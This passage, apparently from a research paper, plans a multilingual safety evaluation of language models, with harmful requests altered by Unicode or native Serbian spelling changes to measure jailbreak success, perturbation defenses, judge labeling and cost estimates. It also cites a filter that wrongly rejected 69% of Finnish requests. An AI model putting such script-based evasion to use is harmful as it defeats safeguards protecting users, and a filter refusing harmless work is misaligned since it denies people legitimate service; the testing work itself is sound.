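- For the models, 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless tasks, each unaltered, with one generic Unicode change, and with one native change. Confusing č with ć is a common Serbian spelling mistake and is possible in both scripts.
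- For the judge, 100 answers per version, which two native or fluent readers label independently.

The model tests require 7,200 prompts, and a perturbation defense that makes ten copies of each prompt adds 72,000 model calls. With 200 requests, an attack success rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Readers assign 600 labels, which takes about ten hours at one minute each. Translation takes longer, although the converter produces the second Serbian version automatically. Readability tests can be quick, since annotators in Seth and colleagues' study typically compared 20 pairs of single words in 30 to 45 seconds. A smaller first test can give a rough ranking but not exact rates, since Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that a reduced version of their benchmark correlated with the full one at about 0.80.

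The full protocol is much more expensive. Testing 200 requests across ten scripts, two models, three kinds of text and four combinations of attack and defense takes 48,000 prompts, or 480,000 model calls with ten copies of each prompt. One could object that hardly anyone will pay for this, and that a rough test in thirty languages would help more people than a careful test in two.

A small test without further controls can be enough to find failures. With only 300 translated requests, Boreiko and colleagues found that their filter rejected 69% of the Finnish ones, which was enough to show that it was unusable in Finnish. But if a filter flags none of 300 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, and the result doesn't show whether the filter would catch an attack. Further controls are needed to show that a defense works in a script, or that the script caused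 a failure.

Even a team with money to pay annotators may not find one for every language. Atil and colleagues were still looking for a Swahili annotator when they published their results. A team in that position can report its Swahili figures as unvalidated and leave them out of the average.
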